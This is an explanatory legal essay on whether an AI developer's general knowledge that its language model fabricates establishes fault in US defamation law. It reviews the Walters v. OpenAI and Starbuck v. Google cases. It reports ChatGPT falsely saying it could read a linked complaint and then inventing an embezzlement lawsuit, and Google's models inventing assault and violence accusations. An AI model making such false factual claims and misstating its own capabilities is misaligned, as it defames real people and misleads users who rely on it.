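# What counts as developer knowledge of a model's propensity to make false claims

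## The fault standards and the two kinds of knowledge

Defamation law in the United States lets a person recover money for a false statement that damages their reputation. Since 2023, plaintiffs have brought defamation claims against the developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. These models sometimes fabricate, which means they present a false statement of fact as true. Such a statement is often called a hallucination. Models have invented lawsuits and criminal records for real people. Developers know that this happens and measure how often, but they usually do not know that a particular answer is false. Much of defamation law depends on what the defendant knew, or should have known, about the statement, so courts and scholars have had to ask whether knowing that a model sometimes fabricates is the kind of knowledge that counts.

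### What a plaintiff must prove

Defamation is mostly state law, and its wording varies. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists four elements: publication to a third party, a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, fault, and harm to the plaintiff's reputation. If a court treats the developer as the speaker, one answer to one user may be enough for publication. Truth is a strong defence in ordinary libel cases, but it does not help a developer whose model has invented a lawsuit. Quinn Emanuel considers fault the largest obstacle for plaintiffs in AI cases.

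States differ on whether their definition of defamation includes fault. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a suit over statements that Google's models allegedly made about the activist Robby Starbuck, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) set out both kinds of definition. Delaware's five elements do not mention fault, while Tennessee's require knowledge of falsity, reckless disregard or negligence. The difference does not matter when the plaintiff is a public figure, because the First Amendment then requires fault in every state.

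That requirement dates from 1964. Under the older common law, a publisher was strictly liable for a defamatory falsehood, however careful it had been. The U.S. Supreme Court changed this in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The newspaper had printed an advertisement supporting Martin Luther King Jr. and student protesters in the South, which contained errors. It put King's arrests at seven instead of four and described police as "ringing" a campus when they had only deployed near it. L. B. Sullivan, the Montgomery commissioner in charge of the police, won $500,000 from an Alabama jury without having to prove any financial loss. The Court reversed, reasoning that if critics of officials must guarantee every factual assertion, they will hold back true statements too, because they doubt they could prove them in court or fear the expense of trying. A public official therefore has to prove actual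 malice, meaning that the defendant published the statement knowing it was false or with reckless disregard of whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to public figures outside government. The proof must be clear and convincing, a heavier burden than the usual civil standard of more likely than not.

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) the U.S. Supreme Court declined to give publishers the same protection against private plaintiffs. Officials and public figures can usually answer a falsehood because they have access to the press. Most have also chosen a position that invites scrutiny, either by holding lasting power and influence or, more commonly, by thrusting themselves into a particular controversy. A private person has made no such choice and has less chance to reply. States may therefore set their own standard for private plaintiffs, as long as they do not impose liability without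 fault. That standard is usually negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable party in the same position would take.

*Gertz* also limits damages. A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and mental anguish as well as lost income. To recover punitive damages or presumed damages, which a jury awards without proof of loss, even a private plaintiff must prove actual malice. Later decisions confined this limit on damages to speech on matters of public concern and left some doubt about whether the bar on liability without fault applies to purely private speech.

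Whether a developer was negligent depends largely on which safeguards against false statements were available and whether the company used them. A court deciding negligence can also charge the developer with constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge of whatever reasonable care would have revealed, even if nobody at the company discovered it. Constructive knowledge is not enough to establish actual malice.

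### Reckless disregard and the people who must have it

"Reckless" has a narrower meaning in defamation law than in ordinary speech, where it can describe someone who never thought about an obvious danger. The Court developed the legal meaning over 25 years.

In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a prosecutor's conviction for criminal libel for attacking the integrity of eight judges. The trial judge had thought it inconceivable that the prosecutor could reasonably have believed the charges. The Court held that reasonable belief was the wrong test, because it would remove protection whenever a speaker could have discovered the truth with ordinary care. The Constitution permits punishment only of false statements that the speaker made with a "high degree of awareness of their probable falsity". A speaker who hates the target but honestly believes the accusation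 is still protected.

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court turned that phrase into a working test in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). A candidate for office had read on television a union member's sworn answers, which falsely implicated a deputy sheriff in crime. The candidate had not checked the accusation with people in the union office who might have known the facts. The Court found no actual malice. It held that the plaintiff must show that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the statement, not merely that a prudent person would not have published it or would have investigated first.

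The justices acknowledged that such a test "puts a premium on ignorance" and favours the publisher who does not ask, but they accepted this to protect open debate about officials. A defendant still cannot win just by swearing to good faith. A jury may well disbelieve the claim if the defendant made the story up, if the story rests on an anonymous telephone call, or if it is so improbable that only a reckless person would repeat it. Obvious reasons to doubt an informant can also show recklessness. Some of these examples fit language models, since a model does make stories up and one could describe it as an informant with a known record of error. It is less clear that a court should describe it that way, because the justices had in mind a person who invents or hears a story and then decides to publish it.

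In *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against an Ohio newspaper that had printed a witness's charge that a candidate for judge had offered her and her sister jobs and a trip to Florida for their help with an investigation. The paper's staff never contacted the sister, who was a key witness, and its editorial director did not listen to taped interviews. The Court repeated that even an extreme departure from professional standards does not prove actual malice by itself. But it reasoned that the jury must have rejected the paper's innocent explanations for both omissions, as well as its employees' testimony that they believed the charges, and it held that the evidence was then sufficient to show actual malice. This kind of fault is usually called purposeful avoidance of the truth. LSD.Law's *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton*,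 a student brief of the case, explains it as a deliberate failure to consult obvious sources that could settle a doubtful story. A failure to investigate is therefore not enough to prove actual malice, but it can support that finding if the defendant was deliberately avoiding the truth.

All these tests concern a state of mind, and the bring-home requirement, also from *Sullivan*, determines whose state of mind counts in an organisation. The *Times* could have checked the advertisement against news stories in its own files, but nobody did. The Court held that having those stories on file did not mean the *Times* "knew" of the errors. A plaintiff has to show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. Those people had relied on the good reputation of the advertisement's sponsors and on a letter from A. Philip Randolph, whom they knew to be responsible, and this was negligence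 at most. It seems to follow that a plaintiff cannot simply combine what one employee knew with what another published. Adams restated the rule in the Google case and remarked that there is little case law on applying it to an AI system, which a whole team builds and manages.

### Why language models fabricate

In pretraining, the first stage of its development, a language model learns from a very large body of text which strings of words are likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that this process leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof goes through an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can do this sorting: count as valid whatever it rates above a set threshold. A model that sorts badly must also generate falsehoods,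 at a rate that satisfies

err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, err_sort is its error rate on an even mix of valid and erroneous statements, |V|/|E| is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The ratio is small too for a fact such as a birthday, where there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to fabricate at least 20% of birthdays. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with openly available weights, for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave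 three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Later training teaches models to admit ignorance to some extent. But developers compare their models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right beats admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They proposed that tests announce a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. Newer work has added to this account more than it has corrected it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that the scoring systems developers train on those ratings reproduce the preference.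 *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, found that models treat these much as they treat rare ones, and earlier studies had shown that models fabricate mostly about what is rare in the training text. A private person whose name appears only once, in an old court record, is also rare in that text. If the pattern carries over to people, models are least reliable about those who most need protection under *Gertz*.

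The lower bound applies to models that have only been pretrained, and fabrication is not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never fabricate. Few people would want to use such a system. A developer therefore has some control over its model's fabrication rate, which is the share of answers to a stated set of questions that contain a fabrication. However, lowering the rate can mean leaving more questions unanswered.

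### Aggregate and instance knowledge

A developer that has measured a model's fabrication rate has aggregate knowledge, which means it knows that some share of the model's answers will be false but not which ones. Instance knowledge is knowing that a particular statement is false. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions about living people and finds fabrications in 3% of the answers. The public then asks a million similar questions. The developer should expect about 30,000 answers with fabrications, and if errors are independent, it can be 95% sure of at least one in the first hundred answers. But its best estimate is still that any single unchecked answer is 97% likely to be free of fabrication.

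The *Garrison* phrase, awareness of probable falsity, gives opposite results when applied to a single statement and to the model's output as a whole. The single statement was probably true, as far as anyone could tell when the model produced it, but the output as a whole almost certainly contained falsehoods. The result also depends on which questions are considered. The same model might be wrong more often than right about obscure people, and a developer that had measured this would be much closer to knowing that a given answer about such a person was probably false.

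Newspapers have aggregate knowledge too. Any editor who runs a corrections column knows that some of next year's stories will be wrong, and the Court in *Gertz* called factual error inevitable in free debate. Courts have seldom had to decide whether that general awareness amounts to fault, because they could ask what the people who wrote and approved the disputed story believed about it at the time. The candidate in *St. Amant* read the accusation out himself. Even in *Sullivan*, where nobody had checked the advertisement against the files, employees had looked it over and seen nothing unacceptable in it. An editor has only aggregate knowledge in unusual circumstances, such as a live broadcast that takes calls from the public.

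The user writes the prompt, the model generates a reply within seconds, and ordinarily no employee reads the reply before the user does. Quinn Emanuel asks how a company could have the required knowledge about statements it did not know the model would generate. The law typically measures fault at the time of publication, when nobody at the company holds any belief about the statement. The people who decided to release the model had only aggregate knowledge of its output.

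A developer may be more like a bookseller than an editor. In *Sullivan* the Court drew on *Smith v. California*, an earlier decision that barred states from convicting a bookseller of stocking an obscene book unless they proved guilty knowledge. The Court reasoned that booksellers would otherwise sell only the books they had inspected, leaving the public with fewer to read. A developer likewise cannot read everything its model writes, although unlike a bookseller, it built the source of the text.

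Courts and scholars have taken five views of whether a developer that knows its model makes false claims is liable for a particular one. The first is that knowing a model errs is not knowing that a given statement is false, as a Georgia court held in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), which the law firm Haynes Boone describes as the first thoroughly reasoned US decision on defamation by AI. The second is that the developer's knowledge begins with notice, meaning a report to it that identifies a particular false output. Some argue, third, that a known fabrication rate can make releasing the model negligent, even if the developer knew nothing of the individual answer. Others hold, fourth, that such a release can amount to reckless disregard, which would let public figures recover as well. The fifth view is that liability should not depend on what the developer knew.

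## The view that knowing a model errs is not knowing a statement is false

Actual malice depends on what the defendant believed about the statement it published. Developers argue that they hold no belief about a reply that no employee has read, and that knowing a model sometimes fabricates does not amount to such a belief. OpenAI took this position when Mark Walters, a radio host, sued it in Georgia over an invented accusation of embezzlement. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), OpenAI argued that the outcome would be the same if the case involved a newspaper, a book or a blog.

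Much of the argument rests on that comparison. If aggregate knowledge were enough for actual malice, every error a newspaper printed would meet that standard, and honest mistakes would lose the protection that *Sullivan* gave them. A similar problem arises with negligence, which means falling short of a standard of care that the defendant could have met. But no developer has eliminated fabrication from a general-purpose chatbot. If releasing a model that sometimes fabricates is negligent in itself, then no matter what precautions a developer takes, it can avoid liability only by releasing nothing. That would amount to strict liability, which *Gertz* does not allow, at least for speech on matters of public concern.

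Under this view, a developer can still be liable if the people responsible knew that a particular answer was false, or if the company neglected precautions that a reasonable developer takes. The claim is only that general awareness of error cannot substitute for either.

### The accusation against Walters

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, sued Washington State Attorney General Bob Ferguson over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who edited the gun-rights site AmmoLand.com and sat on the foundation's board, had a press release about the suit and a copy of the complaint. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and asked for a summary, which was accurate.

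He then started a new conversation, gave ChatGPT a web link to the complaint and asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant. The version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access, and it first replied that it could not read the document. When Riehl entered the link again, it summarized a suit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the foundation. He asked whether it could read the link. It said yes and gave a summary that named the defendant as Mark Walters. Walters, a friend of Riehl's for more than a decade, acted as a spokesman for the foundation but had never been its treasurer or had access to its finances.

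Further prompts produced a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a nonexistent case in which the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb, was supposedly suing Walters. The case number belonged to an unrelated suit. When Riehl asked for news reports, the reply cited a "knowledge cutoff" of September 2021, the date after which the model had little information. He searched online for the accusation, found nothing, and called Gottlieb, who told him that none of it had happened. Riehl took about ninety minutes to establish this, and he never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts but could not reproduce the error. A month later, Walters sued OpenAI without first reporting the error to the company.

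The parties disagreed about what Riehl believed during those ninety minutes. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he saw at once that the summary was wrong. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted Riehl calling the text "very convincing" and saying that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". Both accounts may be right, because Riehl could know that the answer did not describe the complaint he had asked about and still suspect Walters. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl had also testified to suspecting, at one point, that ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in nonpublic files.

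### Three grounds for judgment

Judge Tracie Cason let the case go forward in January 2024. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* rejected OpenAI's objections in a few lines without giving reasons. On May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when no important facts are in real dispute. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's note on the case, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, sets out her three grounds.

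The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning. The test under Georgia law is whether a reader could reasonably understand a statement as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position could not. The model's knowledge cutoff fell well before the lawsuit, it had first replied that it could not open the link, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors. Riehl also had the real complaint and had seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional" answers before. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cason applied a test that gives the reasonable reader "time for reflection", which may be why Riehl's later checking helped OpenAI.

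The second ground was that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice. The third was that he could not recover damages. He had testified that he was not claiming any harm, and Cason held that this rebutted the presumption of harm that normally comes with a false accusation of crime. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because Walters had never asked for a correction or retraction.

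The second ground calls for caution, partly because the first and third would each have ended the case without any ruling on fault. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, describes the suit as so weak that other courts can learn only a limited amount from the result.

### The rulings on negligence and malice

For negligence, Georgia courts compare the defendant with a reasonable publisher in the same position, using the skill and experience normal in the profession. A plaintiff usually needs an expert to establish that standard. Walters offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable developer would follow, or that OpenAI had failed to follow them. OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, reported that every major language model can fabricate, that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce the problem, and that no developer could feasibly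 check answers for accuracy as the model generates them. Cason concluded that OpenAI led the industry in trying to avoid such errors. She also counted its warnings to users as evidence of care.

Walters's remaining argument was that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would fabricate. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports that his lawyer said at the hearing that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash a system" that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that Walters had found no case in which a publisher was negligent merely because it knew it could make a mistake. His rule would make OpenAI liable for every error "no matter the care it took", which she held was strict liability.

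This is a good answer to Walters's argument, which did not depend on how often ChatGPT fabricated or on what else OpenAI could have done. By his reasoning, releasing a model that fabricated in one of every million answers would be as negligent as releasing one that fabricated in one of every three. The answer is weaker against a plaintiff who argues that the rate was unreasonably high or that the developer left out a particular safeguard. Neither argument amounts to strict liability, because a developer could meet the standard by lowering the rate or adding the safeguard.

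Before reaching actual malice, Cason had to decide whether Walters was a public figure. Walters argued that he was not, because there was no controversy about embezzlement at the foundation before ChatGPT's false output. OpenAI defined the controversy more broadly, as the advocacy of gun-rights groups and corruption within them. Cason found that Walters was at least a public figure on gun rights, given his prominence and a radio audience that Walters put at 1.2 million for each quarter-hour. Walters therefore had to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

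Because Walters had not proved negligence, he could hardly prove actual malice, which is a higher level of fault. Cason also rejected the malice claim on its own terms, and here she adopted the developers' view most directly. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports her finding that Walters had not shown that any OpenAI employee could have known that the answer to Riehl was likely to be false. Somebody had to be aware that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false, not just that a mistake was possible. She also relied on OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them. On his blog, Goldman takes this to imply that a developer that takes such steps can never have actual malice. That seems too strong, since Cason was describing evidence that nobody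 had contradicted.

OpenAI also invoked the bring-home requirement. It argued that no employee had drafted, reviewed or known of the answer until after Walters sued, so he could not identify anyone with the necessary state of mind. Walters replied that the rule came from a case about a newspaper advertisement, which people had handled before it appeared. He argued that OpenAI's reading would let a company release a machine that defames people "with impunity" because no person is involved. This is probably the most serious objection to the developers' view. If fault requires a belief about the individual statement, and nobody sees the statement before the user does, a public figure will almost never be able to prove fault, however often the model fabricates.

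### What the evidence left out

Walters wrote little about negligence in his brief. He asserted that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although a section of its motion did so, and said the question was for a jury. He hired no expert to answer White. Another plaintiff might have called one to testify that other developers had safeguards OpenAI lacked, which would have given Cason a factual dispute to consider. As Goldman's blog points out, judging OpenAI by industry practice also favours it, because a company of its size largely sets that practice.

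Walters's evidence of malice was also thin. He relied on OpenAI's disclaimers, White's report and two public remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman had predicted that it would take a year and a half or two years to greatly reduce hallucination, and had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". The remarks show aggregate knowledge, which OpenAI did not deny having. Walters presented no internal test results or testimony from the people who decided to release the model. He did question an OpenAI witness about what the company had done after he sued, and complained that it would not say whether it had taken any measures specifically to stop the accusation from recurring.

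The facts may have supported a stronger argument than the one Walters made. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not open links, so any summary it gave of a linked document could not have come from the document itself. White's report distinguished such requests from those in which the user supplies the text, and Riehl's first conversation had shown the difference. If people at OpenAI knew that the model often answered such requests anyway, they would have had reason to think that those answers, as a group, were probably false, even though most of ChatGPT's answers were not. That is much closer to the awareness of probable falsity that *Garrison* requires, but the record did not show what OpenAI knew about requests of this kind.

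Cason's first two grounds are in some tension. She held that a reasonable reader would have recognised from the missing internet access and the cutoff date that the summary was unreliable, but also that nobody at OpenAI could have known it was probably false. These findings are compatible only because Riehl could see the conversation and no one at OpenAI was looking at it. The developers' view depends on that difference, and would be harder to defend if a developer could identify in advance the kinds of request that nearly always lead to fabrication.

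Other courts don't have to follow a Georgia trial judge's ruling, and there are few decisions to compare it with. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026) counted only nine US defamation claims over AI output. Some later plaintiffs allege facts that Walters lacked. Quinn Emanuel cites a Minnesota solar company, which alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI search summary falsely reported a state lawsuit against it. It also cites Starbuck, who alleges that he notified Google of its models' false statements several times over two years.

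### Disclaimers

Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings when he signed up, in the terms of use, and below the box where he typed his prompts. The warning below the box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Walters treated the warnings as admissions. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins by saying that the story may not be true, and wrote that it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was spreading falsehoods. OpenAI argued, and Cason agreed, that the warnings ruled out reckless disregard because they showed that the company took care to tell users that any answer might be false.

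A developer that publishes a general disclaimer admits aggregate knowledge. But the disclaimer accompanies true and false answers alike, so it doesn't express doubt about any one of them. On the developers' view, it therefore does not prove malice. It is less obvious why a disclaimer should count against malice. A gossip who warns the listener is honest about a doubt but still has it, and under *St. Amant* that doubt is decisive. The best defence of the ruling is probably that a company indifferent to the truth would be unlikely to tell its users to check. This inference is weaker if the company also advertises the model as a reliable source of facts.

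When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, the law professor Eugene Volokh rejected the idea that disclaimers protect developers. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, he argues that users may waive their own right to sue over errors, but not the rights of the person whom the model defames. He adds that libel law has long covered statements that the speaker admits are doubtful. Someone who repeats a rumour can be liable even after calling it a rumour, and the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, applies the same rule to a speaker who says they do not believe the charge. A newspaper could not protect itself by warning on its front page that it sometimes prints inaccurate information. Volokh accepts that a label can work if it marks the text as fiction, but AI companies do not describe their products that way because few customers would want a research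 tool that produces fiction.

Volokh's argument bears mainly on Cason's first ground. The rumour cases show that a doubtful statement can still be a statement of fact, but they do not establish that OpenAI was at fault, because a person who repeats a rumour knows which rumour it is. Even on the first ground, Cason could also rely on the signs in the conversation that the summary was unreliable and on the fact that Riehl had the real complaint. Her decision could therefore be right on its facts even if Volokh is right that a standing disclaimer does not defeat a libel claim. If courts treated a disclaimer as sufficient, hardly any plaintiff could win, because every developer would post one.

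Clay Calvert, who writes on media law for the American Enterprise Institute, had the same worry before the ruling. In *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation*, Calvert (2025) warned that accepting OpenAI's argument would make such suits impossible to win as long as the company gave enough warnings, and that a business that escapes liability has no incentive to improve its product. By June, in the article that quotes Cason's order, Calvert considered the outcome good policy. It encourages companies to be open about errors and work to reduce them, because Cason credited OpenAI with both. It also encourages journalists to verify chatbot output, since they could be liable for repeating it.

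Calvert's later view is persuasive about openness. If courts treated every warning as a confession, developers would have a reason to stop warning people, and users would be worse off. The view is less persuasive about reducing errors. Developers' incentive to reduce them comes from the negligence ruling, but a court reaches negligence only if the disclaimer has not already defeated the claim, and a warning costs far less than a better model. The policy Calvert approves of therefore works best if courts treat disclaimers as one piece of evidence about care, rather than as enough to decide the case.

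Disclaimers may lose some of their weight. A year after the ruling, Inforrm (2026), a media-law blog, observed that the more people trust AI, the more likely they are to accept its answers without checking, regardless of warnings. Riehl was sceptical and had the original document in front of him, but most people who ask a chatbot about a stranger have nothing to check the answer against.

### General and specific knowledge in other areas of law

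Other fields of law have long dealt with defendants who know that wrongdoing will occur but not where, and their rules mostly support the developers. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that hosts users' uploads is protected from liability if, among other conditions, it promptly removes infringing material once it knows about it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that courts have required knowledge of specific infringing activity, even under the clause covering a host that is aware of facts that make infringement apparent. Otherwise the host would have to search for infringement, which the Act does not require. A federal appeals court's 2012 decision in *Viacom v. YouTube* helped establish this requirement. In the earlier case against the file-sharing service Napster, another appeals court also tied contributory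 liability to knowledge of specific infringing files.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) applied a similar idea to terrorism. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for aiding and abetting the attack. They alleged that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations were insufficient because they did not connect the companies closely enough to that attack.

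In March 2026 the Court went further in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) reports that Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 163,000 notices of alleged infringement over two years. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered damages recalculated but upheld Cox's liability for contributing to infringement. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the appeals court reasoned that supplying a service while knowing people would use it to infringe was enough. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, which a plaintiff must show by proving that the provider either actively encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. "Mere knowledge" of what users will do does not establish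 intent. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects the decision to come up in future disputes about AI systems that go wrong in ways nobody designed.

These cases, which a developer could cite, all concern responsibility for what somebody else did. Cox's subscribers copied the music, and the Islamic State carried out the attack. Courts require specific knowledge or intent in such cases because something has to connect the defendant to another person's wrong. Walters's case had no other wrongdoer. Riehl asked for a summary of a real complaint, and nothing in his prompts mentioned embezzlement or Walters until ChatGPT had produced both. In copyright terms, the developer is closer to the person who makes the infringing copy, who can be liable without knowing that it infringes. The First Amendment prevents defamation law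 from going that far, but the comparison shows that copyright's requirement of specific knowledge protects intermediaries, not everyone who lacks that knowledge.

The required state of mind also differs. *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that Ochoa discusses, held that a company is liable for inducing infringement only if it knew of the infringement or was wilfully blind to it. Wilful blindness requires believing that the fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Knowing only of a substantial and unjustified risk is recklessness, which is not enough in patent law, but a public figure suing for defamation can win by proving reckless disregard. Recklessness is narrower in defamation, where it requires serious doubts about the statement, and this reduces the difference between the two fields. Still, a court cannot simply borrow a rule from a field in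 which recklessness never suffices. *Viacom* also interprets a statute that relieves hosts of any duty to monitor, and Congress has passed no equivalent for what a company's own model writes.

Two justices in *Cox* would have kept a broader form of liability that covers providers who aid and abet infringement, but they agreed that Cox was not liable even under that standard. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Rejects Mere Knowledge Standard for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that one reason was that the notices identified only the internet connection used to infringe. A person defamed by a chatbot can usually send the developer the false sentence itself, which is much more precise.

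## The view that knowledge begins when someone reports the falsehood

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Eugene Volokh accepts that a developer designing a model is very unlikely to know that the model will defame a particular person. But once that person reports a specific false statement, somebody at the company knows it is false. If the company then lets the model keep repeating the statement, Volokh argues, it is acting with knowledge of the falsehood or with reckless disregard. That is actual malice, so even a public figure could recover damages.

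This view keeps much of the developers' argument. Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here* includes the same comparison with newspapers that OpenAI used to argue that knowing a model makes errors in general is not actual malice. Walters sued without first reporting the error, so he would have lost on actual malice under this view too.

### The duty to block a reported falsehood

In Volokh's example, a chatbot made up quotations about a man he calls R.R., attributed them to real publications, and described a federal prosecution that there is no record of. If R.R. reports this, an employee can check it by searching the web and a news archive.

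Volokh would then expect the developer to block the claim, which does not require changing the model. The developer would keep a table of assertions it has learned are false. A program would check each finished answer against the table and delete any matching assertions. To handle a new report, the developer would only need to add an entry. Searching for a name near a fixed phrase would not be enough, because models word the same claim differently each time. Any filter would also miss some repetitions and delete some harmless sentences. Volokh accepts these errors because he would require the developer to take only reasonable steps.

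If a developer argued that even this is impractical, Volokh would require the developer to prove it. He thinks a company whose model scores near the 90th percentile on a bar exam can probably recognise a person's name in a sentence about an embezzlement conviction. Developers already filter other output, such as racist role-play. Users get around such filters by rephrasing their requests, but this matters less for defamation because someone who only wants accurate information about R.R. has no reason to try.

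Volokh compares the developer to a reporter who telephones R.R. about accusations against him. R.R. replies that he never pleaded guilty to a federal crime. If the reporter ignores the denial and publishes anyway, Volokh considers it "textbook" reckless disregard, and he cites *Harte-Hanks*, in which nobody at the newspaper listened to the taped interviews. Checking such denials takes newspapers a lot of time in total, and he sees no reason to excuse AI companies from the same work.

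The comparison goes a little further than *Harte-Hanks*. Failing to investigate is not enough by itself, and people accused of wrongdoing often deny it whether or not they did it. R.R.'s denial is stronger than most because he says exactly what is wrong and the reporter can easily check it. Volokh recognises a similar limit. He is inclined to think a developer should not have to investigate who is right when its model accurately repeats an accusation from a credible source and the subject disputes it.

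The reporter also decides to publish after hearing the denial, whereas nobody at a developer decides to publish the model's next answer. To address this difference, Volokh compares developers to bookshops and newsstands, which are liable for defamatory books and papers they did not write once they know, or have reason to know, what is in them. Property owners can likewise be liable for defamatory material that other people post on their premises. He argues that a developer should be at least as liable as these businesses and owners, because it built the program that produces the falsehood.

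The law on continuing to publish is less settled than these comparisons suggest. Volokh (2021) found in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels* that courts had not agreed on whether a publisher is liable for leaving an article online after learning that it is false. On The Volokh Conspiracy, he tentatively argues that it should be, in some cases of negligence as well as actual malice. One objection is that publishers will take down stories they still believe, for fear that a jury will call them reckless. He replies that a newspaper faces the same uncertainty when it receives exculpatory information just before printing, and that the majority in *Sullivan* accepted this remaining risk to speech.

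The question may be easier for chatbots than for old articles. The publisher of an old article can say that it published once, in good faith, and has done nothing since. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so an answer that repeats the falsehood after a report is a new publication by a company that has already received the correction.

### What Starbuck reported to Google

Robby Starbuck's suit against Google tests the theory on more complicated facts. According to Starbuck's *Complaint* (2025), he discovered in December 2023 that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and citing articles that do not exist. It also produced arguments for putting him to death. On December 13 he posted about this on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and asked for a correction. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee who knew two engineers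 working on Bard, contacted him the same day, and he emailed her the details.

He posted again on February 22, 2024, this time also tagging Jack Krawczyk, a senior director on Bard. Krawczyk then began following his account. Two days later Sonnenberg said in an email that she had tried to help and had submitted her resignation. Starbuck alleges that Google corrected nothing. His lawyers wrote to the company on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and he says its legal support team confirmed receipt.

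The lawsuit concerns 22 later outputs from Google's models, dated August 14 to October 17, 2025. These outputs contained claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he was at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Most of the August outputs came from Gemma, a Google model that developers can download and run themselves, and most of the later ones came from Gemini, which had absorbed Bard. Five are dated two days after the second letter, which left little time to fix anything, but the last came more than two months after the letter.

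### Why the Delaware court let the case continue

On July 24, 2026, Adams denied Google's request to dismiss the suit before either side gathered evidence. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim. Federal courts require the claim to be plausible, but Delaware requires only that success be reasonably conceivable, a standard its supreme court has described as closer to possibility. Delaware also lets plaintiffs allege malice in general terms. Adams held that Starbuck must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence later, rejecting Google's argument that he had to meet that standard in his pleading.

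For the purposes of the motion, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory and that Starbuck is a public figure. It did not argue that the 22 statements were true. Adams found the allegations of publication and harm sufficient, so the remaining issue was actual malice.

She relied heavily on the two letters, although neither side had given her copies and she did not know which false statements, if any, they identified. She reasoned that the letters might have identified the same 22 statements and might have reached the people responsible for policing the models' output, and that those people might have been able to act but done nothing. If Starbuck proved all this, he would have evidence of actual malice.

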